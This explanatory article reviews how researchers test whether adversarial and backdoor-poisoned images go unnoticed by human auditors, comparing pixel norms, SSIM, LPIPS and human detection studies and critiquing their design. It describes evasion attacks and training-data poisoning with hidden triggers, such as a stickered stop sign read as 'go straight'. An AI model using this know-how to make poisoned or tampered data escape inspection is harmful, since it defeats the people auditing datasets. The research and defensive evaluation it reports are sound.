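# Human user studies and automated similarity metrics as tests of whether adversarial images escape human auditors

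## What does it mean for an adversarial image to escape a human auditor?

An adversarial image is a picture deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In a typical case from *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of the field by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), a classifier recognises a photograph of a robin with 98% confidence, but names another category after each pixel is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. Papers on such attacks usually also claim that a person looking at the altered image would see nothing wrong with it.

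An image can be adversarial without escaping a human auditor. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, noted that the literature has no consistent definition of an adversarial example. They adopted a broad one that covers any input an attacker designed to make the model err. Much other work assumes a narrower definition, in which the attacker makes a small change to a picture that the model had handled correctly. Only the narrower definition concerns how the picture looks, and "small" there refers to pixel values. Whether people notice the change needs separate evidence.

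A human auditor inspects images to find those that an attacker has tampered with. Stealthiness is the degree to which an altered image escapes the auditor's notice. Two large studies have tested it by asking people. *Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran 20 published attacks on six image collections, scored the resulting images with 24 metrics and gathered more than 30,000 human judgements of them. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) set out a protocol for such studies and had 346 people rate how real the images produced by six attacks look. Three of the attacks recolour a photograph, and the other three regenerate it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

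Some authors also call an attack "stealthy" when it leaves few traces in a model's internal activations or weights, as Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*. Attacks that barely change the picture often leave large traces in the model, so fooling a human viewer is weak evidence that an attack will also evade software that examines the model.

### Where an auditor would meet altered images

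An evasion attack targets a trained model without changing it. The attacker takes a clean image $x$, adds a change $\delta$ and submits $x' = x + \delta$. The attack succeeds if the model gives $x'$ a wrong label, which may be any wrong label or one the attacker chose beforehand. An auditor could catch the attack by looking at the model's inputs.

A backdoor attack starts earlier, when the attacker picks a trigger, such as a small sticker, and gets the model to associate it with a chosen label, often by slipping altered pictures into the training data. Security researchers call this data poisoning, and the US standards agency NIST lists poisoning and evasion among the most widely studied attacks. The trained model behaves normally on clean pictures, so an ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. When the trigger appears, the model gives the attacker's label. In an example from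 Liu and colleagues, it classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as "go straight".

An auditor has two chances to notice a backdoor attack, once when reviewing the training data and again when the trigger is used. For several attacks, Tajalli and colleagues found that the pictures planted in the training data were altered more faintly than those that later set off the backdoor, so anyone claiming stealth has to specify which pictures they mean. Planted pictures can also be rare. Most of the poisoning attacks in their experiments altered either 5% or 0.3% of the training set, and the lower rate is 150 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs.

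Whether an auditor notices a planted image also depends on its label. In conventional poisoning the label is false, so an auditor who finds a ship labeled "cat" can spot the problem without studying the pixels. Clean-label attacks keep the label correct, so the altered pixels are the only visible evidence. A few backdoors need no planted images because the attacker modifies the model directly, and the trigger then appears only when the model is in use.

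### Noise, patches and global changes

Liu and colleagues sorted their attacks, which they ran in 23 settings, by what the change does to the picture.

Twelve settings add faint noise over the whole image by changing almost every pixel slightly. For the evasion attacks that need a cap on this change, the default was 8 of the 255 steps in each colour channel. The content of the picture stays the same, but a viewer might notice grain or mottling, most easily on a plain background.

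Five settings put a local patch on the image, such as a black-and-white square of 4 by 4 pixels, a watermark, or a picture of a mug. A patch covers little of the image but changes that part strongly. All five are backdoors. They use patches because the model has to learn the trigger as a feature, and a bold mark is easier to learn.

The remaining six change the whole image. One shifts its hue and saturation, one applies an Instagram filter, one warps it slightly, and one blends in a faint picture of Hello Kitty. The recolouring and regenerating attacks in SCOOTER also belong here. Fazlija and colleagues call them unrestricted because they are not defined by a limit on how much the pixels can change. One of the regenerating attacks produces pictures that only vaguely resemble the original photograph.

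### The stealth assumption

Most evasion and backdoor attacks rely on people not noticing the alteration when they look at the data, which Liu and colleagues call the stealthiness assumption. The reasoning is that few users can examine a model's architecture, code or parameters, but even a novice can look through a folder of pictures, so an attack that people notice this way is of little use.

The assumption often enters through the mathematics. Guo and colleagues write an attack as a search for the $\delta$ that disturbs the model's output most, subject to

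$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon ,$$

and they give the purpose of the bound as keeping the change imperceptible. A number has taken the observer's place. The same thing happens when authors report results. *DSBA* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack, treats higher scores on one set of similarity metrics and lower scores on another as superior stealth. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, takes small differences in image-quality scores as "demonstrating the good stealthiness of most attacks".

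Gilmer and colleagues doubted that attackers need this kind of stealth. They looked for a real product or service where an attack would work only if nobody could tell the altered input from the original, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter has viewers who will tolerate odd cropping. Gilmer and colleagues did grant that subtlety helps by giving the attacker deniability and more time before discovery. Their argument concerns inputs to a finished model, and it applies poorly to poisoning, because somebody may review the dataset before training and prevent the backdoor by removing the planted images.

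### Three auditors, two meanings of stealth

What an auditor notices depends on what they can compare the image with. Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of auditor. An informed auditor, such as a dataset's owner, has the original of every suspect image and can compare the two side by side. A knowledgeable auditor lacks the original but has other clean images from the same dataset and knows roughly what its contents look like. A referenceless auditor has neither, like a novice who downloads a pretrained model and has never seen its training data.

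For the informed auditor, stealth means that the adversarial image has no visible difference from the original. For the knowledgeable and the referenceless auditor, it means that the image looks normal. An image can have either property without the other. An Instagram filter changes a photograph almost everywhere, and anyone who has both versions will see that at once, but the filtered photograph looks normal by itself. Conversely, many clean images in the standard collections are blurred or have unnatural edges, so an attack that changes one of them invisibly still leaves an image that looks suspicious.

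An owner who had all the originals could use a program to compare the files and would hardly need to look at them. The informed auditor is therefore most useful as a strict test of invisibility, while the other two auditors are closer to cases where detection depends on a human check.

Gilmer and colleagues had drawn much the same distinction from the attacker's side, between an "indistinguishable perturbation", where a person must be unable to detect any change to a given starting image, and a "non-suspicious input", which only has to pass for a real image. They added that the first property depends on the observer's time and motivation to look for differences. *SoK* (2024), which formalises what attackers know, includes the observer in its definition. It posits a distinguisher, a function that takes an image and returns 0 or 1, and for attacks of this sort requires a "human-like" one, with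 the abilities of a person. On either account, stealth depends on both the image and the observer, so a claim of stealth is incomplete unless it specifies the observer.

Whether an image looks normal also depends on what it is compared with. Fazlija and colleagues use the source images, so an attack passes if people rate its output about as real as untouched pictures from the same collection. Requiring the output to look like a good photograph would penalize the attack for flaws in the source images. ImageNet, the large photo collection behind much of this research, contains older pictures with low resolution and uneven lighting that a present-day viewer may find strange, and an altered picture with the same flaws is still normal for that collection.

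### What the similarity metrics compute

A similarity metric is a formula or a neural network that scores how close an altered image is to its original. Write both images as lists of $N$ numbers from 0 to 255, one for each pixel and colour channel, with $\delta = x' - x$ as before. The pixel norms measure the size of $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

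The $\ell_0$ norm counts the values that changed, $\ell_1$ adds up the changes, $\ell_2$ does so with extra weight on large ones, and $\ell_\infty$ records only the largest. (Some authors, Liu and colleagues among them, divide each by the size of the image.) Mean squared error (MSE) and peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) repackage the $\ell_2$ norm:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} .$$

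PSNR is measured in decibels. It rises by about 3 dB each time the MSE halves, and it is infinite for an exact copy. A higher PSNR means a closer match, unlike the norms and MSE, for which a lower score does.

A small calculation shows how these measures can disagree. It compares two changes to a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image, noise that shifts every pixel by 8 steps and a 4 by 4 pixel patch that flips from black to white.

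| Measure | Noise on all 1,024 pixels | Patch of 16 pixels | Smaller change according to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | 1,024 | 16 | patch |
| $\ell_1$ | 8,192 | 4,080 | patch |
| $\ell_2$ | 256 | 1,020 | noise |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 8 | 255 | noise |
| MSE | 64 | 1,016 | noise |
| PSNR | 30.1 dB | 18.1 dB | noise |

Real attacks behave similarly. Liu and colleagues measured a mean MSE of 59.2 and a mean PSNR of 30.4 dB for FGSM, a one-step noise attack. Tajalli and colleagues found that metrics computed on the image itself mostly rank attacks similarly. The main exception is $\ell_\infty$, because patches change a few pixels as much as possible, while warps and blends spread smaller changes across the image.

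MSE and PSNR always rank individual images in the same order, since PSNR decreases as MSE increases, but their averages over many images can disagree. Smoothfool, another noise attack in the 20-attack study, has a worse mean MSE than FGSM (65.3 against 59.2) but a better mean PSNR (34.4 against 30.4 dB). A few badly damaged images can raise the mean MSE a lot, while the logarithm in PSNR reduces their effect.

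All the measures so far treat pixels one by one and would not change if someone shuffled the positions of both images in the same way. The structural similarity index (SSIM) looks at small neighbourhoods. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, started from the premise that human vision is adapted to extract structure from a scene, and that a quality score should therefore register the loss of structure. Within a small window the index compares the two images as

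$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean brightness in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance between the two images, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows. It can run from −1 to 1, and 1 means identical.

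Suppose an attack brightens a flat grey area of value 128 by 8 steps. The variances stay at zero, so only SSIM's brightness term changes, and with the usual constants SSIM is 0.998. Now suppose the attack instead raises half the pixels by 8 and lowers the other half by 8, in a fine checkerboard. Every pixel norm, the MSE and the PSNR are the same as before, but the area now has a texture, and SSIM falls to about 0.48.

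LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, hands the comparison to a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, feed both images to a network that has already learned some other task, such as naming objects, and record its internal activations at several layers. At each position in a layer the activations form a list with one entry per channel, a channel being one of the features that the layer responds to. The method scales each list to unit length, subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies every channel by a weight, squares and sums the result, averages over positions and adds up the layers:

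$$d(x,x') = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw} - \hat{y}'^{\,l}_{hw}\right) \right\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\hat{y}^{\,l}$ and $\hat{y}'^{\,l}$ are the scaled activations for the two images at layer $l$, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $w_l$ holds the weights. A lower score means the images are more similar, and zero means no difference. In the common version, the network stays fixed and only the weights (1,472 of them for VGG) are trained, using people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. LPIPS is the only metric described so far that was built using human judgements, but those people compared general distortions such as blur, compression and shifts, and were not asked to look for tampering.

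Three other kinds of score recur in comparisons with human judgements. The Spectral Angle Mapper (SAM), from remote sensing, treats each pixel's colour values as a vector and measures the angle between the original and altered vectors. TOPIQ uses a neural network to score the quality of individual images, and Fazlija and colleagues use the version that compares each image with its original. Distribution-level scores such as the Fréchet distance compare a set of altered images with a set of clean ones. They summarise the network activations for each set by their mean and covariance, then measure the distance between the two summaries.

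A full-reference metric needs the original image, while a no-reference metric uses only the suspect image. BRISQUE, which *BackdoorBench* applies to poisoned images, is a no-reference metric.

| Metric | Closer match or better quality | What it needs besides the altered image |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $\ell_\infty$ | lower | the exact original |
| MSE | lower | the exact original |
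| PSNR | higher | the exact original |
| SSIM | higher | the exact original |
| LPIPS | lower | the exact original |
| SAM | lower | the exact original |
| TOPIQ (full-reference version) | higher | the exact original |
| Fréchet distance | lower | a set of clean images, and many altered ones |
| BRISQUE | lower | nothing |

The last column corresponds to the three auditors. A full-reference metric uses information that only the informed auditor has, the Fréchet distance uses roughly what the knowledgeable auditor has, and BRISQUE uses as little information as the referenceless auditor has. All 24 metrics in the 20-attack study are full-reference. A good score on one of them is direct evidence about whether a change is invisible beside the original, but only indirect evidence about whether the picture looks normal by itself. The Instagram filter had the worst mean PSNR of all 23 settings,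 12.6 dB, yet Liu and colleagues still count it among the attacks whose output can appear benign to an auditor without the original.

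## Why check similarity metrics against people?

Take a plain grey image of 200 by 200 pixels and alter two copies of it. In the first copy, brighten every pixel by 2 levels out of 255. In the second, brighten only a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, but by 20 levels. The squared changes have the same total:

$$40{,}000 \times 2^2 = 400 \times 20^2 = 160{,}000 .$$

Dividing by the 40,000 pixels gives both copies an MSE of 4 and a PSNR of about 42.1 dB, but the two changes may not be equally visible. The first copy has no edges and looks like the original in slightly brighter light, while the second contains a square with a sharp outline. The first change is larger in $\ell_1$ and the second in $\ell_\infty$, so these norms don't settle which is more visible. Researchers need human judgments to find out which score, if any, matches what people see.

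### False acceptances and false rejections

Anyone who uses a similarity metric to test stealth sets a limit and assumes that people won't notice an alteration within it. The test can produce a false acceptance, where people notice an alteration within the limit, or a false rejection, where they would miss one beyond it.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* that a false acceptance makes an attack futile, because the attacker expects the image to get through but the inspector catches it. With a false rejection, the attacker misses an opportunity, because a search confined to the limit never reaches that image.

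Defenders use the same limits to decide which altered images a model must withstand. For them, a false rejection is usually worse than a false acceptance because it leaves the model unprepared for an image that human inspectors won't catch either. A false acceptance mostly wastes effort on images that an inspector would stop anyway. But if an alteration within the limit changes what people see in the picture, training the model to keep the old label teaches it to label the picture differently than people would. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) raise this more serious risk in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*.

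Both errors occur at a limit that many papers use, an $\ell_\infty$ of 8 levels. *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the 2019 study, gives an example of each. On a photograph of a cat, people didn't notice a change to a central box of 8 by 12 pixels until it reached 35 levels. From 20 levels on, Inception V3, a widely used image classifier, labelled the cat a lynx. Changes of 20 to 34 levels therefore fool the classifier without people noticing, but a defender who prepares only for changes up to 8 levels never considers them. On a photograph of a panda, people noticed the noise from the FGSM attack at 4 levels, so noise of 4 to 8 levels is visible despite being within the limit. Moving the limit can't fix both cases. A limit below 4 would remove the panda's false acceptances but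 add to the cat's false rejections.

### Testing for a single threshold

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

To test the assumption, they first had to state it precisely. The norms $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ belong to a family with one adjustable number $p$:

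$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} .$$

The higher $p$ is, the more the largest changes dominate, and $\ell_\infty$ is the limiting case. The hypothesis is that some value $p^*$ works for every picture. Each picture $x_0$ may have its own threshold $r(x_0)$, but a typical viewer notices an altered version $x$ exactly when

$$\|x - x_0\|_{p^*} \ge r(x_0) .$$

This has a consequence that researchers can check without knowing $p^*$ or $r$. Suppose an alteration moves $s$ of the picture's values by the same strength $a$, some up and some down. Its norm is then $a\,s^{1/p}$. If two alterations move equally many values and both are only just visible, their norms must both equal the threshold:

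$$a_1 s^{1/p} = a_2 s^{1/p} = r(x_0), \quad\text{so}\quad a_1 = a_2 .$$

Two changes to the same number of values should therefore become noticeable at the same strength, wherever those values are in the picture. If people notice them at different strengths, no pixel norm in the family is correct.

The experiment measured just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes at which an observer reports seeing a difference. Sen and colleagues used three photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and altered each in ten ways, which they call directions. Eight were designed for the test and differed in how many pixel values changed (from a single one to all 268,203), whether only red or all three colours changed, and whether the changed pixels formed a box, lay scattered or surrounded the animal's eyes. These eight moved dark values up and bright values down, towards mid-grey. The other two came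 from the attacks FGSM and PGD.

Participants started from the original photograph and used the right and left arrow keys to strengthen or weaken the alteration step by step. They could return to the original at any point, and they submitted the picture when it became just noticeably different. In the eight designed directions, the strength stopped at 128, and participants who still saw no difference could give up. Sen and colleagues recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person did 30 real trials and four attention checks, in which a photograph suddenly turned very noisy at step 20. The researchers excluded anyone who responded before step 18 or after step 22 in any check, which left 42 participants.

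### What people noticed

Two of the alterations to the cat picture each changed 288 red values. The median strength at which people noticed the alteration was 62 when the changed values were scattered across the picture and 37 when they surrounded the eyes. Sen and colleagues compared the two sets of responses with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples come from the same distribution and can account for people who gave up. The p-value was $9.5 \times 10^{-6}$, far below the cutoff of about 0.001 after correcting for nine tests. This result contradicts the prediction for every $p$, so it rules out the whole family.

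The panda shows how far apart the thresholds can lie. Converting the median strengths to PSNR gives the following:

| Alteration of the panda | Values changed | Median strength when people noticed | PSNR at that strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 scattered pixels, all three colours | 288 | 31 | 48.0 dB |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 42.6 dB |
| Central square of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 | 42.0 dB |
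| FGSM noise | nearly all | about 4 | 36.1 dB |
| Whole picture moved towards mid-grey | 268,203 | 9.5 | 28.6 dB |

At a PSNR of 40 dB, an alteration would be visible in the first three rows but not in the last two. The square and whole-picture changes are a real counterpart to the grey image example at the start. Under any norm with a finite $p$, changing more values at the same strength makes the norm larger, so people should notice the whole-picture change at a lower strength than the square, but they noticed it only at a higher strength. Sen and colleagues suspect that the outline of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal.

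Three alternatives to pixel norms also failed. Earth mover's distance treats each picture as a histogram of pixel values and measures the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other. On the cat, people noticed changes to the small box and to the whole picture at very different distances. SSIM gave inconsistent values for the panda's whole-picture change and FGSM noise. The third alternative was the distance between the two pictures' features in the final hidden layer of Inception V3. On the macaw, people noticed scattered red dots at a median feature distance of 1.8, but noticed PGD noise only at 13.6. This gap is expected, because the PGD noise was computed to mislead the same network, so it moves the features a long way while changing the picture little. The study did not include LPIPS, which Guo and colleagues describe as closer to human vision than traditional metrics.

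An incorrect measure can still be a useful approximation. A perfect measure would give the same value for every just-noticeable picture, so Sen and colleagues looked for the one whose values, after rescaling, varied least across participants and directions. This was the pixel 3-norm. The cat's two boxes suggest why an intermediate $p$ does well. People noticed the 8 by 12 pixel box at 35 levels and the 101 by 101 pixel square at 12, a ratio of 2.9. The square has about 106 times as many values, so if a $p$-norm were a perfect measure, the ratio would be $106^{1/p}$, which is 10.3 for the 2-norm, 4.7 for the 3-norm and 1 for $\ell_\infty$.

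The 2020 version uses the same participants but replaces the significance tests with a condition number. For each photograph, this is the largest value that a measure takes at the point of noticing, divided by the smallest:

$$\hat\kappa(d) = \frac{\max_v d(x_0 + a_v v,\, x_0)}{\min_v d(x_0 + a_v v,\, x_0)} ,$$

where $v$ runs over the ten directions and $a_v$ is the strength at which people noticed. A perfect measure would score 1.

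| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-norm | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| 3-norm | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (2-norm) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

On this measure the 3-norm is no longer the best for every image, since $\ell_\infty$ beats it on the panda. The same happens under a second way of estimating the thresholds, which counts the people who gave up. The very large condition numbers warrant some caution, because a condition number depends only on the two most extreme directions. For the panda's 2-norm and 3-norm, those directions are a change to the whole picture and a change to a single colour value. People gave up in about half of the responses to single-value changes, and the medians behind the table leave these responses out.

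Three photographs are enough to refute a hypothesis about all pictures, but too few to show how large the mismatch usually is or which measure is the best substitute. Sen and colleagues also acknowledge that their participants could see the original, which a real inspector may not have. Participants knew a change was coming and watched it grow step by step, so they probably noticed it earlier than someone looking at a finished image would. Everyone did the trials in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have shifted some thresholds. These effects could explain part of a difference like 62 against 37, but they are unlikely to explain PSNR thresholds almost 20 dB apart.

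### Equal norms, different labels

A year earlier, Sharif and colleagues had tested what people see in the images. They recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to sort 25 small images into ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a classifier but not people, and a third saw images altered to fool both, with changes of a similar norm to those in the second group. If people who see the altered version of an image label it differently from people who see the original, the two versions cannot look alike, however small the norm of the change.

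| Norm and size of the change | Images | Correct labels, untouched | Correct labels, altered to fool the model | Correct labels, altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$, 4–5% of pixels on average | handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| $\ell_2$ of 6, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| $\ell_\infty$ of 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1 | CIFAR-10 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

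For the digits, a member of the team edited each image by hand, changing as few pixels as possible until it looked like another digit. People misread the edited digits and rated their certainty at 4.19 out of 5 on average. For the CIFAR-10 images, the researchers altered two groups with the same kind of algorithm, steering it towards a high SSIM in one group and a low SSIM in the other.

The limits on the CIFAR-10 images were generous. An $\ell_\infty$ of 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255, three times the usual 8, and an $\ell_2$ of 6 on such small images corresponds to a PSNR of only 19.3 dB. Sharif and colleagues chose the $\ell_2$ limit by trial because they found no established one. They concede that tighter limits might make it impossible to fool people, though some attacks on the model would then fail too. They also stress that earlier attacks with small norms may well be imperceptible,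 but they found that a small norm doesn't guarantee this.

Images that look alike can also differ in almost all of their values. Sharif and colleagues give the example of a dog picture that was shifted and rotated slightly. It still looks like the same dog, but at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values have changed. SSIM can likewise give similar-looking images a low score and different-looking images a high one. A slightly shifted and rotated horse scores only 0.36 against its original. A portrait scores 0.95 against a version with another actor's face in it, but only 0.87 against a version of itself with added noise.

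Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, give an example with even more closely matched norms. They altered the same handwritten 3 in two ways, with nearly identical $\ell_1$ (10.95 and 10.88), $\ell_2$ (2.69 and 2.67) and $\ell_\infty$ (1.0 and 0.99) norms. One version is almost unreadable, while the other is still clearly a 3. SSIM separates this pair, at 0.39 and 0.58, and Hameed and György used it to limit their own attacks. But success on one pair of digits doesn't make SSIM reliable, since Sharif and Sen had already reported cases where it fails.

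Sen and colleagues criticised the labelling study because people can notice that a picture has been altered and still label it correctly. In a normal-sized photograph, people can spot changes far too small to make them mislabel it. The 97% in the table therefore doesn't show that the altered digits were stealthy, since a person can read a digit correctly and still see stray marks on it. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that labels are only a proxy. They write that researchers would have to test whether observers can tell altered images from unaltered ones to learn whether airport security staff would spot someone in a disguise. The criticism doesn't undermine their main result, because an alteration that makes people take a picture for a different object is certainly visible.

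### Claims that still rest on metrics

Sharif and colleagues recommended in 2018 that researchers use human studies alongside metrics. Seven years later, Guo and colleagues still described such studies as "sometimes conducted". Fazlija and colleagues reviewed work on unrestricted attacks, which have no pixel limit to give even a weak reason to expect that people will miss the change. They cite three papers as examples of neglecting image quality, six that relied only on automated metrics, and seven that used human raters. In their view, none of the seven adequately measured whether people noticed the alterations.

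*BackdoorBench* concludes that most attacks are stealthy. It bases this on seven image-quality scores, including SSIM, a Fréchet distance, BRISQUE and several ratings from a vision-language model, and assumes that people would miss whatever the scores don't detect.

Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) base a more ambitious claim on nine metrics in *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization*. They modified seven attacks and report that, at an equal limit of 16 levels, the new versions improve LPIPS by 17% on average with almost no loss of success against the classifiers. For one attack, mean PSNR rose from 26.9 to 29.5 dB. It is unknown whether people would notice the new version less often. Sen's participants noticed FGSM noise on the panda even at about 36 dB, so both versions could be plainly visible beside the original, though results from one photograph may not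 carry over to others. Using many metrics makes the result less likely to depend on the quirks of one, but all nine could improve while people still notice the changes. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics don't equal human perception and call human studies "the natural next step".

Researchers can also reject a metric without testing people. In *Anti-I2V*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) alter photographs of people so that video generators cannot animate them convincingly. Of the six methods they compared, theirs had the lowest SSIM (0.80) and the second-lowest PSNR (32.2 dB), but the third-best LPIPS. They argue that SSIM and PSNR reflect human vision poorly here, because their method alters colour in a way that people notice less. That may be true, but they tested visibility only with these three metrics, without human judgements that could confirm it.

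Some attack papers include human tests. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) presents M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text, and reports two such tests. In the first, participants labelled 25 altered and 25 untouched images as "perturbed" or "clean". They flagged 42% of the altered images when each pixel value could change by up to 16 levels and 27.4% when the limit was 8, though at the lower limit they also mislabelled more of the clean images. In the second, ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another, and about 30% each from M-Attack-V2 and its predecessor, though all four had the same 16-level limit. Because everyone had to pick exactly half of the images, these percentages rank the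 attacks but do not measure how often people would notice each one.

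## How is a study of human detection designed?

In a study of human detection, researchers show participants a set of images, some of them altered, and count how often the participants notice the changes. The count depends on the question asked, who the participants are, what they know beforehand and which images they see. Liu and colleagues tested the Instagram filter in conditions that differed mainly in the task. Participants noticed the filter 98.6% of the time when they could see the original beside it, but only 33% to 39% of the time when they couldn't.

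### The task

In the simplest task, participants see two images side by side and say whether they look the same. In the first questionnaire of Liu and colleagues, about 18 of the 20 pairs contained an original and its altered version, and the rest contained the same image twice. This puts participants in the position of the informed auditor.

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, also used pairs. Each participant saw 20 pairs of an altered and a clean image and chose one of four answers: the left image is adversarial, the right one is, both look clean, or both look adversarial. A detection counted only if the participant identified which image was altered. Unsure participants could answer that both looked clean. If "left" and "right" had been the only answers, some of them would have picked the altered image by luck or on a faint impression, and the detection rate would have been higher.

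In a third task, participants look for the altered image in a group. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, showed them one altered image with four clean ones. The task was modelled on the human inspection test in the paper that introduced WaNet, a backdoor attack that warps the picture slightly. Liu and colleagues count that paper among the very few that had tested stealth on people. Xiang and colleagues measured the "success fooling rate", the share of groups in which people pick the wrong image. Everyone has to choose exactly one image per group, so a suspicious person can't flag more images than a trusting one.

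That difference in temperament matters a lot when people judge one image at a time, as they did in the first test in the M-Attack-V2 paper and in the second and third questionnaires of Liu and colleagues, which asked whether an image seemed benign or suspicious. The second questionnaire also showed three clean images from the same collection for reference. These tasks come closest to an audit in which the auditor doesn't have the original images. But a participant can raise the detection rate just by calling more images suspicious, so the rate means little unless we also know how often participants called untouched images suspicious.

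Fazlija and colleagues used a five-point scale in SCOOTER, from "definitely modified" (−2) through "unsure" (0) to "definitely real" (+2). Unlike a yes-or-no answer, a rating distinguishes a faint suspicion from a firm conviction. Averaging the ratings loses some of this information, because an attack can average 0 if everyone is unsure or if half of the participants are certain that its images are real and half are certain that they are not.

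### What participants know beforehand

All of these tasks reveal that some images may be altered, and forewarned people probably look harder than others would. If they miss an alteration, unsuspecting people would most likely miss it too, but unsuspecting people might still overlook an alteration that forewarned people notice.

Some researchers also tell participants what to look for. Xiang and colleagues briefed theirs on the typical characteristics of backdoor triggers. Fazlija and colleagues count priming among the threats to a study and wrote their texts to avoid it, but their advertisement read, "How good are you at detecting modified images?" On an instruction page, they then showed untouched photographs beside versions with a social-media filter, strong noise, no colour or unusually sharp edges, and warned that some modifications are hard to see. They made the edited images in their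 comprehension test without using any attack, so that the test wouldn't favour or penalise a particular method. Even so, participants learned from the instructions to look for odd colours and edges, which are largely what the six attacks in the study change.

To reduce false alarms, the same page also explained that the photographs dated from the early 2000s, that their quality might be lower than people were used to, and that indoor lighting can give a real photograph a yellowish tint.

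Incentives can also shift the answers. Fazlija and colleagues offered a leaderboard place to participants who rated many images correctly, and counted a rating as correct if it fell on the right side of the scale. "Unsure" therefore never earned a point, which gave participants a reason to pick a side even when they had little evidence.

Telling participants how many images are altered gives them a quota. In the second M-Attack-V2 test, where participants picked 20 of 40 images, the researchers told them that exactly half were altered. In fact, all 40 were altered, so the detection rates of the four attacks had to average 50%. If the researchers had replaced the most conspicuous attack with a subtler one, the rates of the other three would have risen even though their images were the same.

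Participants may also infer a quota without being told one. In Liu and colleagues' side-by-side questionnaire, about 90% of the pairs differed, so a participant who realised this partway through could start answering "different" whenever in doubt.

### Who takes part

Liu and colleagues chose senior and graduate computer science students at three institutions, reasoning that these students resemble system administrators and users of machine learning. Some of them already knew about adversarial attacks. All 28 participants in Dutta and Zhang's study had a background in machine learning, and 82% were familiar with adversarial examples. Fazlija and colleagues recruited members of the public through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. None of the three studies showed the same images to both experts and lay people, so they don't measure how much expertise changes the result.

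Paid crowd workers need screening, and SCOOTER does this in three steps. Prolific first filters out people who have reported being colour-blind or not fluent in English. The rest then take a colour-vision test and a comprehension test before they see any of the study's images.

The colour-vision test matters because many unrestricted attacks work by changing colours, so colour-blind participants would make these attacks seem stealthier than they are. People look at five images made of coloured dots, four with a hidden digit and one without, and a single mistake disqualifies them. In the first of the six experiments, 17 of the 128 people invited failed, although all had reported normal colour vision. Many of those who failed never chose the answer "I don't see a digit", so the test excludes careless readers as well as colour-blind people. Fazlija and colleagues made that answer more prominent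 after the first experiment.

The comprehension test consists of six pairs of photographs, each with one edited image that the participant has to identify. People pass with at least five correct answers. Someone who guesses gets that far with a probability of

$$\frac{6 + 1}{2^6} = \frac{7}{64} \approx 11\% ,$$

so the test stops most people who are clicking at random. It also has a side effect. People who can't recognise edited photographs are the ones an attack is most likely to fool, and the test removes some of them before the study begins. Fazlija and colleagues limited this effect by dropping the hardest photographs after the first experiment, but their results still describe people who have shown some skill at the task.

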